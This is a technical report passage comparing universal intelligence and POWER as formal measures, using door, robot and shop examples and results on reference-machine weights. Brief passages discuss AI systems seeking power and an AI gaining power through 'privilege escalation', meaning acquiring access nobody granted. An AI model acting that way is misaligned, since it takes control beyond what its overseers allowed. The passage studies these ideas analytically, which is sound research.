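In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a similar quantity called suboptimal POWER. They were troubled that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, although nobody would say a ticket buyer has the power to win. They therefore replace the optimal policy with the policy a particular agent would use for each reward function. In their example, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two final states, or right, where there are three. Two of those three each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number, so the agent will almost certainly never reach them. With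 uniform rewards and a very patient agent, ordinary POWER is ⅔ on the left and ¾ on the right. For an agent that knows only the easy actions, suboptimal POWER is ⅔ on the left and ½ on the right, so it has more power on the left.

The following table shows the four combinations. The table and the four-door example below are original to this report.

| | Achieved value averaged | Optimal value averaged |
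|---|---|---|
| **Environments varied** (dynamics and rewards) | Universal intelligence | Hutter's upper limit |
| **Reward functions varied** (dynamics fixed) | Zero-shot test score; suboptimal POWER | Average optimal value; POWER |

Universal intelligence and POWER are not true mirror images, because they differ in two ways. Mirror images would differ only in which quantity varies and which stays fixed.

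The rows also differ in how close an agent can come to the optimal value. In the lower row, a perfect agent reaches it. Ollivier points out that an agent with no limits on computation could work out the best policy for every reward function in advance and use the right one when the tester names the goal, so its average score would equal the average optimal value. Turner and colleagues likewise note that POWER is the special case of suboptimal POWER in which the agent always uses an optimal policy. In the upper row, even AIXI generally falls short, because it isn't told which environment it is in and has to infer its goal from rewards.

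### Why POWER needs the maximum inside the average

Averaging over goals first and then choosing one policy would make POWER useless, at least for policies that learn nothing about the goal.

Suppose every state has the same average reward $m$, and the policy has no information about the reward function. It does not know the function beforehand and does not see any rewards along the way. Its visit distribution $\mathbf{f}$ is then the same whatever the reward function is, and

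$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[\mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbf{r}\right] = \mathbf{f} \cdot \mathbb{E}_R\left[\mathbf{r}\right] = m \sum_{s} f_s = \frac{m}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last step holds because discounted visits always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The result is the same for every such policy, so there is no best one to choose. Turner and colleagues mention the normalised version, in which a policy that ignores the reward function has a suboptimal POWER equal to the mean reward. They state it for rewards independent and identically distributed across states, but the calculation only needs the mean reward to be the same in every state.

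For the robot with uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, every uninformed policy averages 0.5/0.1 = 5, whether the robot stays in the hall, shuttles between rooms or goes down the stairs. The hall and the basement would therefore both score 5 if the maximum came after the average. With the maximum inside the average, the hall has an average optimal value of 7.7 because the robot can match its policy to each goal, while the basement still has 5.

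If the means differ, averaging first can reverse the ranking. In the earlier example with three goals, the laboratory, office and basement each gave a reward of 1 under one of the goals, and the hall never gave any. An uninformed robot in the hall can get at most 3, because it wastes a step before entering a room, while one in the basement gets 3.3. A measure that took the average first would therefore rate the inescapable basement above the hall.

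Ollivier proves a more general result that covers partial information. If an agent knows only a summary $\Phi(r)$ of the reward function $r$, its best policy is the optimal one for the average of all reward functions with that summary. If the summary contains no information, this is the average over all reward functions, and if it identifies $r$ completely, the average is $r$ itself and the agent obtains the optimal value. Between these extremes, the agent cannot distinguish some goals and has to optimise their average. Ollivier also notes that such an agent never gains by randomising. This holds because the agent in this problem receives no rewards to learn from as it acts.

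A related result holds for the version of universal intelligence that allows punishments. If punishments and rewards balance, $m$ is 0 and every uninformed policy averages 0, as do agents that ignore their rewards in Alexander and Hutter's symmetric case. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls it reasonable for any intelligence measure to give such agents 0.

That paper also extends the idea to all *self-dual* agents, which act the same when every reward changes sign. Some of these agents do pay attention to rewards. For example, one might look for the button with the strongest effect and press it forever, whether the effect is a reward or a punishment. It learns a good deal about its environment but gains as often as it loses. The paper proves that a weighted measure gives every self-dual agent a score of 0 exactly when each agent's score is the negative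 of its dual's. The first condition implies the second because an agent that tosses a coin at the start and then imitates either some agent or its dual is itself self-dual in its overall behaviour. If its score is 0, the scores of the two agents it imitates must cancel out.

### Four doors

A small game with four doors, A to D, illustrates the value of information about the goal. One door gives a reward of 1 every time the agent opens it, and the others always give 0. Each door is equally likely to be the rewarding one, and the agent has ten tries.

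| Paying door | No feedback: always A | Learns from reward: tries A, B, C, D in turn and stays with the one that pays | Told the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **8.5** | **10** |

Without feedback, the agent's choice on any try is unrelated to which door gives the reward, so each try succeeds with probability ¼ and ten tries give 2.5 on average. An agent that rotates through the doors or chooses at random also averages 2.5, though its rewards are spread more evenly over the four cases. This is the earlier result for uninformed policies, with a mean reward of ¼ and ten visits. The doors' rewards have equal means, though they are not independent, because exactly one door gives a reward.

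An agent that learns from reward loses one try for each wrong door it opens. It is equally likely to open zero, one, two or three wrong doors, so it loses 1.5 tries on average and gets an average reward of 8.5 from its ten tries. No policy without prior information can do better. By try $t$ the agent has opened at most $t$ different doors, so the chance that try $t$ is rewarded is at most $t/4$ for the first three tries and at most 1 after that. These upper bounds add up to ¼ + ½ + ¾ + 7 = 8.5. An agent that is told which door has the reward opens it ten times and gets 10.

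The average of 8.5 is the kind of score universal intelligence gives. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the four rows are four environments, and the same policy is used in all of them. (To respect their limit on total reward, the door could give a reward of 0.1 each time, which would change the averages to 0.25, 0.85 and 1.) Since 8.5 is the highest average a single policy can get, it corresponds to AIXI's score. An agent that ignores its rewards scores 2.5 on the same measure.

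The average of 10 is the average optimal value of the agent's position. Dividing it by the ten tries gives 1, which is the position's POWER if every try has equal weight. An agent that was told which door to open would score 10 in a zero-shot test if it acted perfectly. If it always misread the instruction and opened the next door along, it would score 0, but the average optimal value of its position would still be 10. Only the rewards vary in this game, so Hutter's upper limit is also 10.

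Averaging before maximising therefore gives 2.5 if the policy can't see its rewards and 8.5 if it can, while maximising before averaging gives 10. Policies in Turner and colleagues' main definitions depend only on the current state, so averaging first would give 2.5. Legg and Hutter can put the policy outside the average and lose much less, because their policies remember rewards and can adapt.

Partial information leads to scores in between. Suppose a tester says only that the paying door is A or B, or that it is C or D. An agent that gets this hint but never sees a reward averages 5, which is the best possible in Ollivier's setting. If it also sees its rewards, it averages 9.5.

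#### When the gap closes

With more tries, the learner's average loss stays at 1.5. Over 1,000 tries it gets an average of 998.5 out of 1,000, which is almost the same reward per try as an agent told which door is right. Hutter's convergence theorem applies to AIXI and to the policy with the best average over any weighted list of environments, as long as some policy approaches the optimal reward per step in all of them. Under that condition, for a fixed world with a list of possible reward rules, the best score of the kind Legg and Hutter use and the average optimal value would agree per step in the long run, which is the closest link between opposite corners of the table.

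The theorem doesn't apply if mistakes are permanent. Suppose the first door the agent opens locks the other three. A learner has only one guess, so on average it gets the reward on a quarter of its tries, however many it has. An agent that is told which door has the reward still gets it on every try. The robot's one-way staircase has a similar effect, because a robot that goes down to look for a reward can't go back up to use what it learns.

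Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward can also prevent the gap from closing. Suppose the rewarding door gives ½ on the first try, ¼ on the second and so on, and the agent can continue forever. An agent that is told which door to open gets 1 in total. The learner can't recover the reward it misses while searching, so it gets 1, ½, ¼ or ⅛, depending on how many wrong doors it opens, for an average of about 0.47. An agent without feedback averages 0.25.

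### Moving the reward or moving the doors

In one case, varying the goal and varying the dynamics are the same thing. Suppose the agent now pulls one of four handles, numbered 1 to 4, each connected to a different door. It perceives only the reward, not the door or anything behind it.

At first, handle 1 opens door A, which has a reward behind it, and handle 2 opens door B, which does not. A tester could change the goal by moving the reward from A to B. Or the tester could change the dynamics by leaving the reward behind A and swapping the connections, so that handle 2 opens A and handle 1 opens B. Either way, handle 2 now leads to the reward and the other handles don't.

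In general, let $w(i)$ be the door that handle $i$ opens and $R(d)$ the reward behind door $d$. The agent perceives only $R(w(i))$. If $\sigma$ is any rearrangement of the doors, then

$$(R \circ \sigma) \circ w = R \circ (\sigma \circ w).$$

The left side rearranges the rewards and keeps the old connections, while the right side keeps the old rewards and rearranges the connections. Each policy has the same history in both cases, so it achieves the same value. There are 24 ways to connect the handles to the doors, and each handle opens the door with the reward in 6 of them. Averaging over connections with a fixed reward therefore gives 2.5, 8.5 and 10 again.

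Legg and Hutter define an environment only by what the agent perceives, so under their definition the two changes produce the same environment, and there is no answer to whether the goal or the dynamics changed. Turner and colleagues would distinguish the two changes, because one alters the reward function and the other alters the dynamics.

The equivalence fails once the agent can see where it is, because recognising places helps when the route to its goal changes but not when the goal itself changes. Suppose the agent sees each room it enters but not the rewards, and door A leads to a laboratory. If the laboratory always has the reward and the connections vary, the agent can pull handles until it sees the laboratory, then stay with that handle, which gives 8.5. If the connections are fixed and the rewarded room varies, seeing the rooms doesn't help, and the agent gets 2.5.

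Optimal value avoids this complication, because it assumes the best policy for the given dynamics and goal in any case. Turner and colleagues use rearranged rewards to compare positions without committing to one distribution of goals. For example, put a reward of 1 in a single location of the robot's building and compare the optimal values from the hall and the basement:

| Location that pays | From the hall | From the basement |
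|---|---|---|
| Hall | 10 | 0 |
| Laboratory | 9 | 0 |
| Office | 9 | 0 |
| Basement | 9 | 10 |

Turner and colleagues describe such a comparison as a vote, which the hall wins three to one. They prove that a state cannot lose this kind of vote if its options include a copy of the other state's options. The hall meets this condition because staying in the hall is like staying in the basement, apart from the location. One could get the same four rows by always putting the reward in the laboratory and moving the laboratory around the building. In one row, the laboratory would be at the foot of the one-way stairs.

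However, rearranging rewards can only imitate buildings with the same layout, so it can't give the robot a way back up the stairs. Legg and Hutter's sum also includes buildings with a return staircase, more rooms or doors that change places, and none of these corresponds to a new goal in the original building. Goals and dynamics are therefore interchangeable for only part of what universal intelligence averages over. Where they are interchangeable, swapping them connects the two rows of the table but doesn't remove the difference between achieved and optimal value.

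### What a mirror theorem would need

The two averages are therefore dual only in the loose sense that one holds an agent fixed and the other holds a situation fixed. Alexander and Hutter's dual agents are dual in a stricter sense, because reversing the sign of every reward twice restores the original agent. No comparable operation turns a policy's universal intelligence into a state's POWER and back.

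In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) prove a result that can properly be called a mirror image. Their setup has no rewards. They treat an agent as a rule that gives the probabilities of the next action after any history, and an environment as a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent.

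Abel and colleagues measure influence with *directed information*, which counts how many bits one sequence contributes to the later course of another. An agent's empowerment is how much it can influence what it observes, and its *plasticity* is how much its observations can influence what it does. They prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. Suppose the environment shows the result of a fair coin toss and the agent always repeats it. One bit passes from the environment to the agent, and it counts as both the agent's plasticity and the environment's empowerment. If the agent always takes the same action instead, both quantities are zero.

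The same exchange does not turn universal intelligence into POWER. Universal intelligence keeps an agent fixed and averages over environments, so its mirror image would keep an environment fixed and average over agents, for example with simpler agents weighted more:

$$\sum_{\pi} 2^{-K(\pi)}\, V(\pi,\mu).$$

This would measure how much reward simple agents tend to collect in the environment $\mu$, or roughly how easy $\mu$ is. Unlike POWER, it would not vary the goal, because $\mu$ already contains it, and it would not take a maximum over policies.

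Calling universal intelligence and POWER duals in the strict sense would require a transformation that turns a policy and a distribution of environments into a state and a distribution of reward functions with the same score. The transformation would also have to account for the maximum over policies in POWER. An agent with a low score can occupy a state with high POWER, so an agent's score does not in general equal the POWER of its state.

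A bound on the difference is a more realistic aim. Hutter's inequality shows that the best single policy cannot beat the average of the optimal values, and his theorem on long-run rewards shows when the two converge per step. He also notes that for some sets of environments, no policy can approach the optimum in every environment. The set of all computable environments is one of these, because it contains traps like the locking doors. In the original four-door game, the gap is 1.5 tries. A useful theorem would bound the gap for given dynamics in terms of how long it takes to find out the goal and how much an agent can irreversibly lose while doing so.

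## Does the score belong to the agent or to its situation?

Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, could almost serve as a definition of power. In an online forum exchange that began with this problem, one participant pointed out that a billion dollars would vastly increase anyone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, yet nobody would call the money intelligence. Physical strength, charisma, good looks and friends in high places raise the same problem. Rich people can pay for an education and perhaps become more intelligent, but they can also use their money in ways that have nothing to do with thinking.

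Another participant replied that the objection confuses two abilities. Being able to achieve many different goals in one fixed environment is having power or resources, while being able to get high reward in many different environments is intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. A billion dollars is part of the state of one environment, so an agent can't take it to the next. According to the reply, an agent takes only its reasoning abilities with it.

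The reply is right about the formula for universal intelligence, but it depends on a clear line between the agent and everything else. (In this section, "environment" includes the rule that issues rewards, except in connection with POWER, where it means the dynamics alone.)

### Where the money goes

Suppose a shop has four items, one of them free. A shopper takes one item and keeps it forever. Each item's worth is an independent random number between 0 and 1, printed on its label. A shopper with an empty wallet can take only the free item, and one with a full wallet can take any of the four. A careful shopper reads the labels and takes the best item it can afford, while a careless one takes the nearest item it can afford.

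| Wallet | Careless shopper | Careful shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.65** |

In Legg and Hutter's terms, the shop with an empty wallet and the shop with a full one are different environments. The careful shopper scores 0.65 when the two are weighted equally. Filling its wallet doesn't change this score, because the average already includes both environments. Turner and colleagues would treat the wallet as part of the state, so POWER is 0.5 with an empty wallet and 0.8 with a full one, whoever the shopper is.

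For Legg and Hutter, physical strength, like money, belongs to the environment. They treat an agent as only a policy, which could come from an algorithm or from "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". If one button is marked "lift", a weightlifter and a child who always press the same buttons as each other are the same agent, and the environment determines whether anything leaves the ground. Legg and Hutter also count a person's culture as part of the environment.

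### Charisma, knowledge and bodies

The first participant was not convinced. The reply might mean that only intelligence helps in every environment, but the definition requires only a wide range of environments, and a billion dollars would have helped people in almost any job or country between 1900 and 2020. Some knowledge that people count as intelligence, such as the birth and death dates of US presidents, is useful far less often.

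The reply might also mean that intelligence is part of the agent while resources are part of the environment. Charisma and strength are then awkward cases, since people usually think of both as belonging to a person. In humans, all of these abilities, including intelligence, arise from the physical body.

The second participant had meant the latter reading. Legg and Hutter's measure evaluates learning algorithms. An algorithm can be charismatic if it has built-in social skills or learns them easily, but it makes no sense to call an algorithm physically strong. The second participant conceded that the boundary is less clear when the agent is part of the world. The first accepted that the definition works with these background assumptions, but noted that the informal sentence leaves them out.

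The concession matters because the formula separates agent from environment only after someone has decided what counts as an action. For example, door D in the earlier game with four doors and ten tries might be too heavy for a robot with a weak arm. If an action is a command from the robot's computer, the arm is part of the environment, so the game with a weak arm is a different environment from the ordinary game, where every command works. The program can still send the command "open D", and it still averages 8.5 in the ordinary game.

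If an action is a movement of the arm, however, the weak robot is an agent that never opens D. It gets 10, 9 or 8 when the reward is behind A, B or C, and 0 when the reward is behind D, so it averages 6.75. The robot is the same in both descriptions, but its strength affects the agent's score only in the second.

Knowledge can also belong to either the agent or its situation. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent may need to know many things, as long as it can use what it knows. They regard the ability to solve a difficult problem immediately as a matter of experience rather than intelligence, but their formula doesn't separate the two. If an agent's program contains the presidents' dates, they can raise its score in environments where they are useful, whereas the same dates in a notebook are part of the environment. A person's score would also depend on whether the test started at birth or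 at the age of twenty, because the later test would treat twenty years of experience as part of the policy.

Even money, which is part of an agent's situation, can improve the agent itself. An AI agent with a billion dollars could buy more computing time. The tests of MC-AIXI showed that extra computation can improve a policy, and under universal intelligence, the whole improvement counts as the agent's. This resembles the forum example of the rich person who pays for an education.

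### POWER for imperfect agents

Ordinary POWER has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the actual agent altogether. Suboptimal POWER puts the agent back in. Turner and colleagues represent the agent by a function, $\text{pol}$, that takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns a policy. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows about. For $\gamma$ below 1, the definition is

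$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[(1-\gamma)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\right],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the agent's first action.

Turner and colleagues also show how the score rises as an agent learns. In their example, the agent starts at a fork between left and right, and there are five final states, two of which each require a single rare action. The table gives the agent's score at the fork if it is very patient and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

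| What the agent knows | What it does | Suboptimal POWER at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the dynamics | Acts at random | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | Goes to the best of three final states | 3/4 |
| Everything | Goes to the best of five final states | 5/6 |

The agent's position is the same in every row, so the entire increase comes from the agent. Turner and colleagues conclude that limited agents can gain power either by improving $\text{pol}$ or by moving to a better state.

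Both ways appear in the shop example. The four values above the averages are suboptimal POWER values, with the wallet as the state and the shopper as $\text{pol}$. The table also shows why a score can't always be divided between agent and situation. The careful shopper with a full wallet gets 0.8. If either the money or the care is missing, the score falls to 0.5. The extra 0.3 requires both, so no part of it can be assigned to the money or the care alone.

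Suboptimal POWER comes close to measuring an agent if one fixes the state and compares different versions of $\text{pol}$, but the resulting ranking applies only to that state in that environment. An agent that has found the two rare actions would score higher at the fork, although this knowledge may be useless elsewhere. The agent also can't learn from rewards as it acts, because its policies depend only on the current state. Any learning happens between versions of $\text{pol}$, and the formula does not describe it.

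Scoring a learner would require a rule that produces a suitable $\text{pol}$ from experience in any world, and then an average over worlds. This would be much like Goertzel's measure, in which the agent also receives its goal but has to learn the dynamics.

### Presidents and physicists

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes a conversation much like the forum exchange. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

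Patel argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that make large numbers of people cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although he and many other inventors helped make Britain powerful. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. He accepts that AI can seek power, but thinks that training AI systems on tasks such as coding doesn't make them much better at getting it.

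The Stalin example is a good objection to Patel's informal definition but a weak one to universal intelligence. An office is part of the state of the world, like the wallet, so it doesn't carry over when the same policy is run in another environment. The skills that won the office are harder to classify, because a talent for persuading people can be part of a policy, as the forum exchange established for charisma. Patel agrees that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

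One reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that human power depends on combining different people's abilities. An AI might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social intuition, and run thousands of nearly identical copies that work together. The reply adds that a leader with great authority may not see what physics and technology would let him do with it. In Turner and colleagues' terms, his position has high POWER, but his own suboptimal POWER is lower.

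Zvi Mowshowitz answers a similar claim in his newsletter post *AI 169: New Knowledge* (2026). He agrees that the most powerful people are usually not the most intelligent, but says this holds only within the human range, for a mind acting through a single human body. The shop illustrates how a narrow range can hide an effect. If every shopper is careful, their results differ only because their wallets do, even though care is worth 0.3 to anyone with a full wallet. A weak correlation among people who differ little in intelligence therefore can't show how much power a far more intelligent agent could gain, nor does it show that such an agent would succeed.

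*Intelligence as privilege escalation*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes the power people have because of their position, which it calls "keyholder" power, from power gained through intelligence. It compares the second kind to privilege escalation, which in computing means gaining access rights that nobody granted. The post suggests that such escalation may become harder as people put more of the world's assets behind robust controls. If the post is right, even the power an agent can gain through intelligence depends partly on its situation.

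### What would settle the matter

One solution would be to draw a principled line between agent and environment. The first forum participant suggested that intelligence helps an agent both choose plans that fit its values and carry them out, whereas money mainly helps it carry them out. This fits the careful shopper, but money can also help with choosing, since a rich shopper could hire someone to read the labels.

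For software, a more practical test is to copy the program to another machine and count whatever is copied with it as part of the agent. This includes the program's stored knowledge but not its bank account. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects that software's behaviour depends on the hardware that interprets it, so a program alone has no definite level of performance. The test could specify the hardware as well, but then part of the machine would count as part of the agent.

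There may be no uniquely correct line between agent and environment. Because of the symmetry that Abel and colleagues use in their work on plasticity, the formalism alone can't show which side is the agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. If the same is true of intelligence, the weak robot's scores of 8.5 and 6.75 are both correct, each for its own choice of what counts as an action.

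The other solution is a measure that doesn't need a line between agent and environment. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) calls their clear separation the first strong assumption behind Legg and Hutter's definition. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes space-time-embedded intelligence, a framework Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring developed in response to unrealistic assumptions behind AIXI, such as that the agent has perfect memory and can't modify itself. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that simulates the agent, and uses the environment as the reference machine for measuring the complexity of the agent's behaviour.

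Bennett likewise treats cognition as part of the environment, and says this makes objective claims about intelligence possible. He still describes systems by their inputs and outputs, though, and *The World Is Bigger!* describes an agent the same way. These approaches don't place the agent outside the world, but a tester who wants to score one part of the world still has to decide where inputs enter that part and outputs leave it, which for the robot means deciding whether the arm is included.

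## How far the choice of weights decides the result

Universal intelligence and POWER are both weighted averages, so the weights may be responsible for any ranking they produce. A ranking that survives reasonable changes of weights reflects something about the agents or positions being ranked, and one that flips mainly reflects the weights. (When this section discusses agents' scores, "environment" includes the rule that issues rewards. When it discusses POWER, the word means the dynamics alone.)

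Agents cannot be ranked without weights on the environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that if every computable environment is allowed, no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Whenever one agent beats another in some environment, a different environment reverses the result. That environment can bring both agents to a point where they act differently, then give full reward forever after the second agent's action and none after the first agent's.

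### Reference machines that rig the score

Legg and Hutter take their weights from Kolmogorov complexity but leave the choice of reference machine open. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows how to construct, for any environment, a machine that gives it half of the weight and gives all the others together as little as one likes. To favour chess, for example, the machine runs chess when it reads the one-bit program "1", and runs every ordinary program only after a prefix of eleven zeros. Chess then has a weight of ½, and everything else together has less than a thousandth. On a more ordinary machine, which Legg and Hutter's definition also allows, chess would hardly count.

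Leike and Hutter use a similar method to choose weights that give AIXI a low score. Suppose AIXI uses the weights from one machine and presses the left button first. A second machine can assign a weight of 0.999 to an environment that gives no reward forever after a left first press and the maximum reward forever after any other first press. Under the second machine's weights, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different button scores at least 0.999.

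Bad weights can also make AIXI itself behave badly. Suppose a game has two versions. In the ordinary version, door A gives a reward of 0.3 at every try and door B gives 1. The strict version is the same until the agent opens B, and from that try on both doors give 0. An agent with ten tries that gives the strict version a weight of 0.9 expects a total reward of 3 from always opening A and 1 from always opening B. It therefore stays with A and never learns which version it is in, because A gives 0.3 in both. A tester who gives the strict version a weight of 0.1 would score this agent at 3 and an agent that always opens B at 9.

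Leike and Hutter call weights of this kind a *dogmatic prior*, and they prove that one exists for any computable policy. The prior gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does the same and performs worse than a coin toss. Under another machine's weights, such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a machine whose weights put the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

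These results assume rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and perceptions, and a discount function whose weights have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter's original measure has no explicit discounting and a slightly smaller set of environments, so the theorems apply to a close variant of it. The threat also works only on an agent that gives weight to future rewards. With a horizon of one step, AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences.

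Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions gives every policy the same score when agents care only about the first $m$ steps. In the simplest case, with two possible actions, the machine reads $m$ random bits and reverses the agent's action wherever the bit is 1. The environment then receives random actions whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and has to be rebuilt for a longer lifetime.

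Defining a natural machine is harder. One suggestion is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one. But for the dogmatic prior, a ten-bit translator in one direction is enough to make AIXI follow the prescribed policy whenever it expects more than about a thousandth of the maximum reward. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the standard machine and the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description. Leike and Hutter also point out that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. They mention that Markus Müller tried to average over all machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the average he needed does not exist.

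### No free lunch

An alternative is to give every environment the same weight, which is possible if there are finitely many. Hibbard proves that, under certain conditions, every agent then gets the same score. His result is a version of David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, under which all optimisation methods perform equally well on average over all finite problems.

A variant of the door game shows why. At each of ten tries, each of four doors gives a reward of either 0 or 1, and all $2^{40}$ possible patterns have equal weight. An agent averages a total of 5 whether it stays with a door that gave 1, always leaves a door that gave 1, or always opens A. For any door and any try, the patterns can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in that door's reward at that try. The agent has the same history up to that point in both patterns, so it is equally likely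 to open the door in each. If it does, it gets 1 in one pattern and 0 in the other, so past rewards carry no information about future ones.

Hibbard uses the same pairing for deterministic environments with finitely many states. His proof requires that environments with the same number of states have equal weights. It also requires that no environment returns to an earlier state during the test, since an agent could then go back to a state where it had received reward. He argues that the physical universe never repeats a state, because some irreversible process is always occurring somewhere. People can still predict a good deal because new situations resemble old ones.

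The theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's weights, which favour regular environments, such as one where door A always gives the reward. But it shows that a useful measure has to favour some environments over others. Hibbard concludes that the weights must enable agents to predict the future from the past, and that they should be spread over many environments so that no single one dominates.

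### Symmetric machines

Alexander and Hutter propose excluding some bad reference machines by requiring every environment to have the same complexity as its dual, in which every reward has the opposite sign. One can modify any reference machine to meet this condition by starting each program with a bit that sets the sign of the rewards, as Legg and Veness did.

Agents that ignore their rewards score exactly 0 under the following conditions. Rewards can be negative as well as positive, and an environment counts only if every agent's expected total reward in it exists and lies between −1 and 1. The binary code for histories must also be *suffix-free*, meaning no code word is the ending of another, so that the modified machine can detect where a program stops and its input begins.

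The chess machine shows that this is only a partial remedy. After the modification, chess and reversed chess, in which losing is rewarded, each have a weight of ¼. Suppose each environment is an endless series of games in which the right result adds ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and the wrong result subtracts the same amount. A program that always wins gets 1 in chess and −1 in reversed chess, so these two environments add nothing to its score. A program that wins the first game and then aims for whichever result is rewarded gets 1 in chess and 0 in reversed chess, which adds ¼. The second program scores higher because it uses its rewards, but the modified measure is still almost entirely a test of chess.

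Symmetry doesn't remove dogmatic threats either. In the game with the strict version, reversing the signs changes 0.3 to −0.3, but doors that have stopped giving rewards still give none. Receiving 0.3 from door A rules out reversed rewards, so the strict version again has nine tenths of the remaining weight.

Alexander and Hutter also suggest, as an exercise for the reader, machines on which relabelling the actions leaves an environment's complexity unchanged. "Always press left" and "always press right" then get the same score, so a tester could not single out one of them as the most intelligent policy. A chess specialist using the relabelled actions would still do well on a suitably modified chess machine. Alexander and Hutter don't regard all such bias as a fault, since someone who wants to measure chess ability could choose the machine for that purpose.

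### A dead end with maximal POWER

Since POWER averages over reward functions, a distribution that always gives the same reward function can give any position high POWER. Turner and colleagues note that if only a dead end gives reward, it has the highest possible POWER. In the robot's building, the basement is the dead end. The following table gives POWER at $\gamma = 0.9$ when one location always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0.

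| Location that pays | POWER in the laboratory | POWER in the basement |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0 |
| Laboratory | 1 | 0 |
| Office | 0.9 | 0 |
| Basement | 0.9 | 1 |

In the last row, the basement ranks above the laboratory because a robot in the laboratory has to go through the hall first. To say that the laboratory gives more power in general, we need a reason to discount this row. Turner and colleagues provide one by comparing reward functions that differ only in which states get which rewards.

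Suppose the rewards are 0 in the hall, 0.2 in the laboratory, 0.1 in the office and 0.9 in the basement. The basement then has a POWER of 0.9 and the laboratory 0.81. If the laboratory and the basement swap rewards, the laboratory has a POWER of 0.9 and the basement only 0.2. Such a swap reverses the ranking whenever the basement starts out ahead. A robot in the basement can only stay there, and a robot in the laboratory can also stay where it is. After the swap, the laboratory is therefore worth at least as much as the basement was before. The basement is now worth no more than the laboratory was before, because a robot in the laboratory could already earn that reward by staying there.

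The swap thus pairs every reward function that favours the basement with one that favours the laboratory. No two share a partner, because repeating the swap restores the original. So for any given list of rewards, at least as many arrangements favour the laboratory as favour the basement, and sometimes more do. For example, the rewards 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 can be arranged in 24 ways. The six that put the 1 in the basement favour the basement, and the other 18 favour the laboratory.

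Turner and colleagues prove this for any two states in a finite world if the first state's visit distributions include a copy of all the second's that are strictly best for some reward function. The copy must be made by swapping pairs of states and leaving the rest unchanged. The result holds for every discount factor and every distribution over bounded reward functions. Rearranging the states in such a distribution produces a set of distributions called its *orbit*. In each orbit, the first state, which has more options, has at least as much POWER as the second under at least half of the distributions.

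That half includes ties, and there can be many of them. If the site had 96 more buildings that the robot could reach from neither room, and only one location gave a reward, the laboratory would rank higher in three cases, the basement would rank higher in one, and the two would tie in the other 96. The theorem also compares only two states at a time. Most rearrangements may rank A above B, and most may rank B above C, without most of them ranking all three in that order.

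If rewards are independent and have the same distribution in every state, permuting the states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The state with more options then has at least as much POWER.

### Eight doors

How much extra options help still depends on the distribution. In the four-door game, an agent that knew which door gave the reward got 1 per try. The table compares that game with an eight-door game under several assumptions about the rewards.

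| Rewards and information | Four doors | Eight doors |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one door pays 1, and the agent knows which | 1 | 1 |
| Independent uniform rewards, and the agent knows them | 4/5 | 8/9 |
| One uniform reward, the same behind every door | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exactly one door pays 1, and the agent has ten tries to find it | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The first three rows give optimal value per try. With independent rewards, this value rises because each new door is another chance of a high reward. If exactly one door has a reward, the optimal value stays the same, because a reward of 1 was already certain to be available and the new doors only change where it is likely to be. The value also stays the same if every door has the same reward, because the new doors are copies of the old ones. The last row gives the score of an agent that has to learn from its rewards. The extra doors make its task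 harder, since it opens an average of 3.5 wrong doors instead of 1.5.

The first row doesn't contradict the permutation theorem, because the theorem compares two positions under the same reward functions and the two columns use different sets. If one of eight doors gives a reward of 1, then averaged over which door it is, an agent that can open all eight gets 1 and an agent that can open only the first four gets ½.

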